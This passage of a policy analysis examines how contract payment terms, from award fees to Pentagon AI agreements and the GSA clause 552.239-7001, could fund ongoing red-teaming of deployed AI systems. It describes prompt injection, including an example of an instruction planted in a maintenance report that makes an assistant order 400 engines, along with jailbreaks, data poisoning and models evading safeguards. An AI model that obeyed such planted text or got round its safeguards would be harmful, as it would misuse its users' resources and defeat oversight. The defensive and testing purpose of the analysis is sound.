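Formulas held back more money but didn't clearly produce better work. Of the 27 incentive-fee contracts that GAO examined, 52% had overrun their target price or were likely to. An Army programme to destroy chemical weapons missed a milestone by more than a year despite a fee for meeting it, and the department blamed technical difficulties that no contract language could have solved. In the model's terms, *k* was too high for the reward to matter. GAO also cited studies since the 1960s which found that the prospect of future government work can motivate a contractor more than extra profit on the current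 contract.

### What the reforms changed

The Pentagon told its buyers in 2006 to use rollover only in exceptional cases, and in 2007 to pay nothing for unsatisfactory work and at most half the fee for satisfactory work. Congress then extended the effort to other agencies. In October 2009 an interim rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2008-008, Award Fee Language Revision* (2009), banned rollover and required agencies to collect data on whether the fees worked. A later defence rulemaking, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Award-Fee Contracts* (2011), addressed the timing of fees and included a plan to make 40% of the fee available at the final evaluation.

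The restrictions on rollover had a large effect where officials applied them. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) reports that only 4% of the defence programmes in a sample of 50 contracts still used rollover, compared with 52% in the earlier study. GAO estimated that eight programmes would save more than $450 million by October 2010. On one satellite contract, the vendor received none of its $10 million fee because its work was unsatisfactory. It wrote to ask for another chance to earn the money, but the Air Force refused.

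More specific criteria helped too. The Joint Strike Fighter programme began using formulas for software performance, combat capability and cost to set about 30% of its award fee. The contractor's scores in those areas fell, and the programme paid almost $29 million less in under two years. The old scores were probably too high, since nothing suggests that the aircraft suddenly got worse.

These savings are fees that the government didn't pay, and GAO had no measure of whether the products improved. Most agencies also kept paying nearly all of the available fee. The median payment was 91% at the Energy Department, 95% at Health and Human Services and 83% at Homeland Security. The Pentagon's own figure for 2007 was 93%. An Air Force official said a contractor had to do "a pretty bad job" to get a rating of "good", which still paid more than 85% of the fee.

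The officials who decide on fees also have incentives. GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately* reports that Congress cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million one year because the programme had rolled over fees it hadn't paid. A programme manager who expects to lose unspent money has a reason to rate the vendor's work satisfactory. An agency that withholds a payment after a system fails an attack test could face the same pressure, unless it can spend the money on repairs or further testing.

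Rollover also returned in another form in the F-35 programme. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that all 110 aircraft Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. For some earlier batches, the contract paid part of the on-time fee for aircraft up to 60 days late. For later batches, officials realised that the company would earn almost none of the fee, so they gave it what GAO called a second chance. They changed the contract to redirect over $100 million to the company's software laboratories and a similar sum to repairs, hardware and test equipment.

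The officials had some justification, because software problems were causing much of the delay and better laboratories might reduce it. But a vendor that sees an agency spend a missed bonus on repairs will expect the same next time. An agency can avoid this by pricing repair work separately from the start, so that funding for it doesn't depend on a failed test.

The F-35's engine contract shows what happens when fees and penalties are out of proportion. Pratt & Whitney could earn fees for passing quality tests and keeping assembly time down, and faced penalties for late delivery. In 2024 it delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days. The penalties on three production batches came to over $10 million, but the fees for quick assembly more than offset them, and the company still earned tens of millions of dollars in incentive fees overall. Late parts from suppliers were a major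 cause of the delay, so the company may have had much more control over assembly time than over delivery. It would have been rational to concentrate on whatever paid better and was easier to improve, even though the government needed the engines on time. A chatbot contract with a large bonus for quick answers and a small penalty for leaked records would have the same fault.

### Payments that followed results

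A few defence contracts tied fees to an event that officials couldn't easily reinterpret. In 2002, the Missile Defense Agency rewrote the award-fee plan for the Airborne Laser, an aircraft built to shoot down missiles. Until then, the contractor had received 95% of its fees despite delays and rising costs. The new plan made $73.6 million depend mainly on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The demonstration didn't happen by then, and the agency paid none of that money.

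That is better for taxpayers than the usual 90%, but the agency still had no working laser. A strict payment rule protects buyers' money more reliably than it gets them a working product. For an AI system already in public use, the agency needs a power besides withholding payment, such as the right to disconnect the chatbot until the vendor fixes it.

Under another missile-defence contract, the contractor for the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system would receive $25 million for a successful early flight test and give the government a $15 million credit for a miss. A hit was therefore worth $40 million more to the contractor than a miss, although the largest bonus was $25 million. An attack test could work the same way if the vendor has enough money to pay the credit.

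The clearest saving in the 2005 study came from the Patriot missile, where an incentive-fee contract cut the cost of early production by $42 million. Officials credited a cost model they had developed on the previous contract. They could set a demanding target because they already knew what the missile should cost. Few agencies know what attack success rate to expect from a good chatbot after six months, so a target in a first contract may be too easy or impossible to meet. An agency could collect test results in the first year and tie substantial payments to results in the second.

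Frequent evaluation worked for three contracts to renovate the Pentagon because officials could easily judge a few months of construction. GAO doubted it would work for long development projects, where a quarter's progress may mean little. Red-teaming a finished chatbot is more like construction, since each round takes weeks and gives a result straight away.

Some contracts also let the government recover money when a fault appears later. In an intercontinental missile programme, the government could take back fees from earlier periods if it found deficiencies after paying. NASA's rule, *Award fee evaluations*, makes interim fees provisional when the contract is for a delivered item, such as a satellite. The final evaluation decides the total, and the contractor refunds any excess. For services, NASA treats each period's evaluation as final because it assumes officials can measure the work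 definitively at the time.

A hosted chatbot is legally a service, but it has the same problem as the satellite. Nobody could definitively measure its safety in December because the June attack didn't exist yet. The agency would do better to copy the satellite rule and make part of each period's payment provisional until later testers have had a chance to break that version of the system.

The F-35 programme also uses a holdback. In July 2024, it began accepting aircraft that couldn't yet fight, partly because more than 100 might otherwise have been parked at the factory. By May 2025 it had accepted 174. It withholds about $5 million per aircraft and releases part of the money when Lockheed Martin reaches certain goals, such as showing that the weapons work. This is a useful precedent for accepting an unfinished system while keeping some leverage, but it doesn't yet show that the leverage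 works, since the company was already years behind on upgrading these aircraft.

The GAO reviews support strict, specific payment rules better than they support large rewards. They repeatedly show that officials with discretion pay out most of the money, and that clear conditions prevent this. They don't compare similar programmes with and without fees, so they can't show how much extra work each dollar of reward produces. The *k* in the model remains unknown, and applying evidence from fighter aircraft to chatbots adds more uncertainty.

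### Fixed prices as the default

The US government has moved further towards paying for results. Executive Order 14402 of 30 April 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), makes fixed-price contracts the default. The order's definition of fixed-price contracts includes those that tie profit to performance measures "when appropriate". The agency head must receive a written justification for any other type, such as cost reimbursement or hourly rates. The agency head or a delegate must also approve these other contracts above $100 million at the Pentagon, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at Homeland Security and $10 million elsewhere. Research and development, early work on major systems, and emergencies are exempt from that approval.

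Agencies apply a somewhat narrower version. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) tells them to require the approved justification only at or above those thresholds, starting with solicitations issued on 15 July 2026. Below the thresholds, officials still have to explain in the contract file why a fixed price wouldn't suit. The guidance also covers contracts that pay a fixed sum for a set amount of work, whatever the result. Two weeks of red-teaming for a flat fee could easily be one of these.

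The thresholds should not be an obstacle for most AI purchases. In a mixed contract, only the part without an ordinary fixed price counts towards the limit. The benefits agency could buy the chatbot at a fixed price and $300,000 of red-teaming by the hour, and stay far below $10 million. The bigger obstacle may be a cautious contracting officer who avoids the extra paperwork because fixed prices are now the policy.

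The order's reasoning is sound for a product that the government can describe completely. A vendor with a fixed price gains from every cost it cuts, and the order presents this as an advantage. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's prison example shows why the same incentive is dangerous when the contract leaves out something important, such as attacks invented after delivery. But the order allows a better contract, which sets a fixed price for each round of testing and ties part of the vendor's profit to the results.

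The older limits on award fees still have a legal basis. The General Services Administration's rewritten contract rules retain the laws that link fees to results, according to Koses in *Support of Executive Order 14402*. An award fee would be an odd choice for the attack test, though, because the 2009 rule reserves such fees for work that officials can't measure objectively. A fee set by a formula fits attack results better, and a small award fee could reward the vendor for dealing with new flaws openly and quickly.

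### An agreement that pays for savings

Under a September 2026 Pentagon agreement for AI services, the vendor earns money only if it cuts the government's costs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed an other transaction agreement worth up to $100 million in the first year with Red Cell Partners, a firm that creates and funds technology companies. Red Cell is the main contractor, and the companies it has invested in do the work. They pay all the initial costs and receive a percentage of any savings they can prove. Red Cell gave the hypothetical example of an AI auditing tool that lets the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts.

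The $100 million is a ceiling, and neither side has published the percentage. The 20% and 30% shares in Red Cell's *Shared Savings* are illustrations. Vendors could also have income besides the savings, although officials and the firm describe savings as their only income. A Red Cell spokesperson told Vincent that a company that cuts an existing contract could keep part of the savings and also "sell ongoing services".

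Red Cell's *Defense Contracting Is Broken. We Want to Fix It* argues that ordinary contracts reward vendors for spending, while this one rewards them for results. The firm says a similar arrangement in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, returned $2.5 billion in one year. Red Cell has an obvious interest in the comparison, but Medicare does have such an arrangement. As a safeguard, it requires groups of doctors and hospitals to meet a quality standard before they can share in the savings.

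The public descriptions of the Pentagon's agreement include no such condition. If payment depends on savings alone, a vendor gains nothing from looking for new attacks on its auditing tool, unless a failure would threaten the savings or its follow-on sales. It may lose money by looking, since every repair adds to the costs it has agreed to bear. This is a case of Holmström and Milgrom's problem in which only one task, producing savings, is measured.

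Among other uses, Red Cell suggests that AI could prepare the documents for an authorization to operate in six weeks instead of 6 to 12 months, and cut the cost of each package by 70%. Much of that work may be repetitive, and automating it wouldn't necessarily weaken the review. But a vendor that earns a share of what the department saves on security approvals also profits if the checks become less thorough, which is hard to detect from a budget.

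The Pentagon says it will judge the pilot by mission outcomes, cost efficiency and whether the approach is practical. It could keep the shared-savings model and add a condition like Medicare's by releasing the vendor's share only after the AI tool has withstood a new round of attacks. The department would also have to count the cost of that testing before calculating the savings, or the vendor would have a reason to oppose every test.

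## How do defence contracts test AI once it is in use?

The Pentagon used other transaction agreements for its deal with Red Cell and for its best-known purchases from companies that build the most advanced AI models. It could therefore have made payment conditional on red-teaming after delivery. Nothing public shows that it did, although most of the terms remain unpublished.

### The 2025 agreements

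In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each award has a ceiling of $200 million, according to the office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The companies are to develop "agentic AI workflows" for various missions.

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million when it signed the four contracts. Its *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) shows $1,999,998 for OpenAI, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same amount each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, evidently the company that signed for xAI.

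The OpenAI figure had barely changed nine months later. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract database's record of the agreement as of March 2026, shows that the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and the potential value rose by one dollar. Such databases can be out of date or miss orders placed through other contracts, so OpenAI may have earned more from the Pentagon than the record shows.

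All four are "fixed amount" prototype agreements. Agreements of this kind usually pay at milestones, but the notices don't list any milestones, identify who decides whether the company has reached one, or mention red-teaming. The money comes from "research, development, test and evaluation" funds, a very broad budget category, so the name doesn't mean that anyone set money aside for testing.

The gap between the contract ceiling and the amount committed gives the Pentagon a lot of unused leverage. Suppose a company would keep 10% of any further orders as profit, or about $20 million of the remaining $198 million. If failing a red-team exercise cut its chance of getting those orders by 10 percentage points, passing would be worth about $2 million in expected profit, as much as the Pentagon committed at signing. The Pentagon would have to tell companies beforehand that red-team results will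 affect later orders, or they would have no reason to prepare.

### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, gives no prices, milestones or testing terms. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether all eight were already fully authorized to use those networks, and that Pentagon spokespeople didn't respond to a request for more information. WTOP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) notes that it was also unclear how much the agreements changed for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which had long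 done classified work.

More is known about who controls the safety settings. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026) quotes part of the company's contract for classified work. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other protective software around the model. The quoted terms require rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but only "before deployment", and this requirement comes from a Pentagon directive that already applied.

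OpenAI also promises that after delivery it will keep updating its classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses, and that its researchers will help improve the systems. This could be valuable, but the stated purpose of the classifiers is to check that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. They may do little against an enemy who hides instructions in a document the model reads. The published language also doesn't provide payment for finding flaws or set a deadline for repairing them.

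Google, by contrast, agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which credits The Information. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* describes the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. Each adjustment calls for at least a short retest and makes blame harder to assign. If an attack gets through a filter that Google loosened on request, Google can reasonably say the government is at fault. OpenAI's arrangement avoids that problem, but the Pentagon can't time its retests unless OpenAI tells it about changes.

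Users are changing these systems too. By May 2026, over 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. That is too many to red-team by hand, so a contract would have to set priorities, perhaps starting with agents that can send data outside the network.

### What the Pentagon bargained for

Anthropic isn't among the eight companies because it refused a contract term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. Anthropic refused.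 In March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

A federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026) wrote in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

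The dispute shows how much pressure the Pentagon can apply. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, about a thousand times what the Pentagon committed to it in July 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that other companies accepted similar terms. A buyer this strong could probably have obtained the right to keep attacking the models and required suppliers to repair them. But the public dispute was about what the Pentagon may do with a model and hardly touched on testing.

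The outcome may also make vendors more cautious about repairs. The appeals court's majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation. If a vendor discovers a dangerous new attack six months after delivery, the quickest repair may be a stricter filter, which will also block some legitimate requests. After seeing Anthropic's case, the vendor might delay that repair or keep it very narrow. The contract could prevent this by stating how many legitimate requests a security repair may block before the vendor needs permission.

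There is some evidence, though weak, that AI companies would accept red-teaming tied to payment rather than avoid defence work. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. The respondents found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and they preferred flexible, negotiated contracts that let them improve a product in stages. Short rounds of attack and repair fit that preference better than a long list of fixed requirements. The evidence is weak because Bowne asked about contracting in general, and did so when the AI market was very different.

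### From the test range to the network

The Pentagon has an elaborate system for testing what it buys. Suppose an Army office buys an AI assistant that reads maintenance reports and orders spare parts. Engineers first carry out developmental testing, which checks that the assistant meets its specification, for example that it matches each fault to the right part. The vendor does much of this testing under the contract, and the Army programme pays for it. The vendor has a direct financial interest in the result, because a failure can delay acceptance or a milestone payment.

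Operational testing examines whether ordinary soldiers can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. Each service has its own testing organisation, separate from the office that buys the system. Realistic conditions include an enemy, so red-teaming fits naturally into these tests. For example, a tester could plant an instruction in a maintenance report and see whether an AI assistant follows it and orders 400 engines. After a bad result, the vendor may lose its next order but usually keeps the money it has already earned.

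Federal law requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production. That works for a missile because the vendor wants to begin production. A hosted assistant has no production line, so there may be no comparable point at which a large payment depends on testing. A prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling is also too small to count automatically as a major programme.

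Many software projects follow a separate route called the software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon set up in 2020. A programme on this pathway aims to give users working software within a year and then updates it at least annually, with automated tests throughout. In March 2025 Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software development. It suits continued red-teaming because the Army decides whether to accept each new release. If the contract also prices releases separately, the vendor has money at stake on each one. But automated tests mostly repeat known checks, and the company that supplies the underlying model may replace it between releases.

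The assistant also needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. A conventional authorization often lasts up to three years. Under continuous authorization, which the Pentagon described in a 2022 memorandum, a team can release updates without seeking approval for each one. The team must first show that it constantly monitors its security controls, actively defends against intruders and builds software securely.

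The monitoring can be continuous without including attacks on the model. It is good at finding unpatched software and strange network traffic, but it may miss a planted instruction, which arrives as ordinary text in a maintenance report. Continuous authorization also doesn't pay the vendor. An official who sees too much risk can withdraw it and stop the Army from using the assistant, but the vendor may still be entitled to its subscription fee unless the contract ties the fee to the authorization.

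| Kind of check | When it happens | Who usually pays | What the vendor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Mostly before acceptance | The programme, partly through the vendor's price | Acceptance or a milestone payment |
| Operational testing | Before wide use, and sometimes again later | The programme and the service's test organisation | Future orders |
| Release tests on the software pathway | With each release | The programme | Payment for that release, if priced separately |
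| Continuous authorization | Throughout use | The programme and the operators of the network | Permission to run, and its fee only if the contract links them |

### A red team in development and a smaller test office

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing the skills needed for operational testing of AI. In 2025 it began the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which aims to build a red team that others can copy, able to attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. The attacks of interest include poisoning the data a model learns from, placing printed patches to confuse a camera, and stealing a model. Researchers had shown many such attacks in laboratories, but the military had no established way to measure how well they worked in the field.

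SABER could eventually give buyers tested tools and people who know how to use them. It wouldn't make vendors fix anything, because DARPA pays the researchers and has no contract with most of the vendors whose products the researchers might attack. To require fixes, a programme office would have to write the red team's findings into its own contract. SABER also focuses on battlefield vehicles, so the Army's spare-parts assistant would probably need a different team. The Pentagon has also run crowdsourced red-teaming exercises on chatbots, but only occasionally.

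In May 2025, while DARPA was starting SABER, Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office oversees operational testing across the services, and Congress created it in 1983 so that someone independent of the buyers would report on whether weapons worked. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

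The services kept their own testers, and the legal duty to test major programmes didn't change. Most frontier AI prototypes were probably outside the office's regular oversight, so the cut matters more directly for aircraft and missiles. But the office had issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems only in December 2024, and it now has about half as many people to check compliance.

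### What Congress has required

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two main sections on AI security. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to set a department-wide policy for protecting AI systems against threats such as planted prompts, jailbreaks, tampering and model theft. The policy must cover testing and monitoring over a system's lifetime. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for companies that supply AI, and to make that framework part of its contract rules.

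Section 1513 could help a contracting officer more than an internal policy for officials, because contract rules bind vendors. Its effect depends on what the Pentagon puts in the framework. If the standards mainly cover locked server rooms, staff checks and network security, a vendor could meet all of them and still sell an assistant that obeys a planted maintenance report. Neither section ties a vendor's payment to the results of attacks after delivery. Another part of the act bars certain suppliers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, from providing systems to the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The remaining suppliers' products still need testing.

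Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 act by early December 2026. Its AI security proposals include measures against insider threats, meaning employees who spy or steal. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, apparently for this act, would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on insider threats within 180 days. Senator Jim Banks has said he worked on a provision requiring AI contractors to report possible insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would help an enemy practise attacks in private. But a model can still be easy to hijack even if the staff of the company selling it are loyal.

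The Pentagon can write standard AI clauses without waiting for Congress. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes templates the Pentagon issued in October to carry out President Trump's order on "ideological neutrality" in AI. They include instructions for bidders, a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, and language for the final contract. Officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A template for red-teaming after delivery could take the same form, with blanks for the number of rounds and the repair deadline.

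### Would the Banks–Gillibrand bill pay for testing?

In October 2026, Republican senator Banks and Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. Vincent (2026) gives the most detailed public account in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

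The bill would also require a company to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. The company would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was material. Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill on military AI in June, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). According to PolicyRisk, that bill has the same deadlines, and its reports would include the steps taken to contain and repair the problem.

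Vincent describes the October bill as requiring the Pentagon to vet vendors continuously, but the measures Vincent lists all concern reporting. They don't fund red teams or require anyone to test a system with a new attack. The companies would initially pay for the reports, but could pass on the cost by raising their prices.

Reporting can still change what a vendor does about flaws it already knows about. In the earlier example of the buried-letter attack, repairing the flaw was cheaper than hiding it only if the chance of discovery was above 10%. If a false certification added an assumed $1.6 million in penalties and lost contracts to the $400,000 that discovery already costs the vendor, that threshold would fall to 2%.

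The bill does much less about flaws that nobody has found. A vendor that doesn't look for new attacks can truthfully certify every 90 days that it knows of none. The seven-day deadline also starts when the company discovers that a problem is material, and a company could take months to reach that conclusion about an awkward result. Regular attacks by an outside tester would solve both problems, since the tester can give the vendor and the Pentagon the same finding on the same day.

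The $100 million threshold may also miss some dangerous cases. Each of the 2025 agreements meets it if the rules count the $200 million ceiling, but not if they count only the $2 million committed at signing. Even a rule based on ceilings would leave out a small company with a $5 million contract for the Army's spare-parts assistant, unless its model supplier had to report on its behalf. A threshold based on what the system can do would catch more of the dangerous cases, but officials would find it harder to apply than a dollar amount.

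### Benchmarking after acquisition

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, recommends in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* that the Pentagon test AI models before buying them and keep testing them in use. The proposal would add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, drawing part of the increase from $500 million allocated to AI for the combatant commands, which direct military operations. The money would pay for staff, simulated missions and the Pentagon's own benchmarks. A central repository would keep the results.

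If the Pentagon kept a repository of its tests, it could easily rerun them whenever a vendor replaced its model. Tests the Pentagon designed itself could also include classified details that a vendor doesn't know, such as how a particular enemy jams communications.

The testing that continues after deployment is mainly benchmarking. The proposal would give red-teaming to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit of the Chief Digital and AI Office, and recommends doing it "prior to deployment". A benchmark can show that a model has become worse at identifying vehicles since last year, but it is much less likely to reveal an attack that someone invented last week. The proposal would be stronger if the same unit tested the model again after deployment, using new attacks.

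The $10 million budget is also small. According to the proposal, benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions of dollars, so the money might cover only a few models, or one model several times. Vendors would have to take part in benchmarking before an award, but a poor result two years later would not reduce their payment unless a contracting officer had written that into the contract.

The proposal doesn't set a timetable for retesting because experts haven't agreed on one, and it calls for the Pentagon to study the question. Specific events are probably a better starting point than a calendar. The Army could retest its assistant after the same events that would prompt the benefits agency to retest its chatbot, such as a change of model, and once a year if none of them happens.

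## How do civilian agencies secure the right to keep testing?

Civilian agencies have published more of their AI contract terms than the Pentagon has. The most important is a standard clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) that has, since October 2026, given agencies a right to test certain AI systems while they are in use. The clause builds on instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management.

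### What the White House requires

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, in a way that reflects what it expects in real use. If the vendor won't reveal the code or the model, the agency can query the system and study the answers. Once the system is in use, the agency must keep monitoring for harm to the system's performance or security, with more testing and periodic human review where feasible. It must also watch for changes to the system, its data and its use. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

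A program that decides who receives benefits is clearly high-impact, but the benefits chatbot may not be, because it answers questions and looks up records without deciding anything. An agency could therefore comply with the memorandum and never retest the chatbot, even though the chatbot can leak a claimant's address.

M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchases. It tells agencies to negotiate terms that let them keep evaluating an AI system during the contract and that require the vendor to notify them before adding new AI features. Agencies have to come up with the contract wording themselves and find money for the evaluations, since a memorandum can't appropriate funds.

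M-26-04, from December 2025, is about political bias. It carries out an executive order that lets agencies buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts and collect documents such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy. Under the order, if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service.

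### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 in March as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA announced the final text on 28 September, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, and it took effect on 19 October.

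The clause is a class deviation, a change GSA has made to its own buying rules before going through formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. According to Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The benefits chatbot therefore qualifies if the agency buys it through a GSA contract, but a program that sorts applications without using a language model doesn't, even if applicants could easily fool it.

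The table compares the start and end of this process. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a guide for private buyers, gives the fullest account of the final terms on testing and model changes.

| Term | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of the live system | Allowed at any time, using the government's own benchmarks | Right kept |
| Tools and interfaces for the tests | The vendor must provide them | The vendor must make best efforts to provide them |
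| Changes that weaken safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | Same deadline |
| Access to a successor model before a switch | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Same periods, but weaker duties if another company retires the model |
| Suspension | Until the vendor deals with performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |
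| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Forbidden | GSA dropped the ban in June |
| Payment for testing or repairs | None | None reported |

GSA doesn't plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of its rule changes. The July version of GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that now contains the clause, suggests using AI tools to compare the old and new rules.

### Testing the live system

The March draft gave agencies much of what they need for a good retest. They could test the system as deployed and configured for government users, so the result would reflect their own settings and connected databases. The vendor had to supply an interface for automated testing, because typing thousands of prompts into a web page is impractical. The government's test questions and methods counted as government data, which it didn't have to disclose to anyone. If the government kept them secret, the vendor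 couldn't tune its product to the questions, and a model would have been less likely to recognise them.

The final text requires the vendor only to make "best efforts" to provide the interface. That is a demanding standard in contract law, but a vendor can meet it and still fail to deliver. Zava suggests trying the testing route during a pilot, and on the real service, since a demonstration on a separate connection wouldn't show how the deployed system behaves. This is good advice for agencies too, because they have the most influence over the vendor before they sign, when they can make a working interface a condition of acceptance.

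The right to test covers "automated assessments". A program that replays saved attacks would qualify, and one that searches for new attacks probably would too, but a person inventing attacks by hand may not. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in cases where automated search failed, so the clause is better suited to replaying old attacks after a change of model than to finding new ones. An agency that wants human red-teamers should order them separately, preferably as a line item.

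Secrecy also makes repairs harder, because a vendor that learns only that its chatbot failed can't fix much. The March draft allowed but did not require the government to give the vendor its test results to support repairs. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft kept unannounced tests and secret benchmarks. The government had to reveal them only if it took action against a vendor over biased AI. It could have suspended a chatbot for leaking records without showing the vendor the prompt that caused the leak. The agency would do better to give the vendor each attack that works and keep the rest secret.

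The clause clearly improves on the ordinary commercial terms in one respect. Under the codified version of those terms, a vendor's licence that forbids adversarial testing could outrank the government's right to inspect. GSA made its clause part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first when contract documents conflict. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government vendors, asked GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to limit this priority to terms on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, which would probably have left the right to test unprotected. According to Wiley's alert, the final clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

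Testing could still be interrupted if the vendor resells another company's model, because that company's abuse filters might detect a large number of attack prompts and close the account. To prevent this, the agency may have to register its test accounts beforehand, which makes the tests less of a surprise.

### When the vendor changes the model

The final clause gives the vendor seven days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less accurate. In the March draft, the notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor had evaluated it and any new limitations, and Zava's account of the final clause is similar. An agency could use the notice to plan a retest. But as Zava points out, the seven days begin when the vendor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it long after the new version went live.

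A vendor that doesn't test its updates may never identify a weakness. The seven-day deadline in the Banks–Gillibrand bill has the same gap. The word "material" is also vague, so a vendor that turned off a model's step-by-step reasoning to save money could say the change was too small to report. The agency could prevent this by setting a reporting threshold in its own order, such as a rise of a few percentage points in the success rate of its saved attacks.

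According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft also required 30 days' notice before a planned change, such as replacing the model. Advance notice is more useful for testing because it doesn't depend on whether the vendor thinks the new model is worse. Under the March draft, the parties to an individual order could change the terms on model changes, but not those on government testing, so a vendor could have negotiated to remove the notice requirement. In June, GSA removed that option and required the contracting officer's written authorization for any adjustment.

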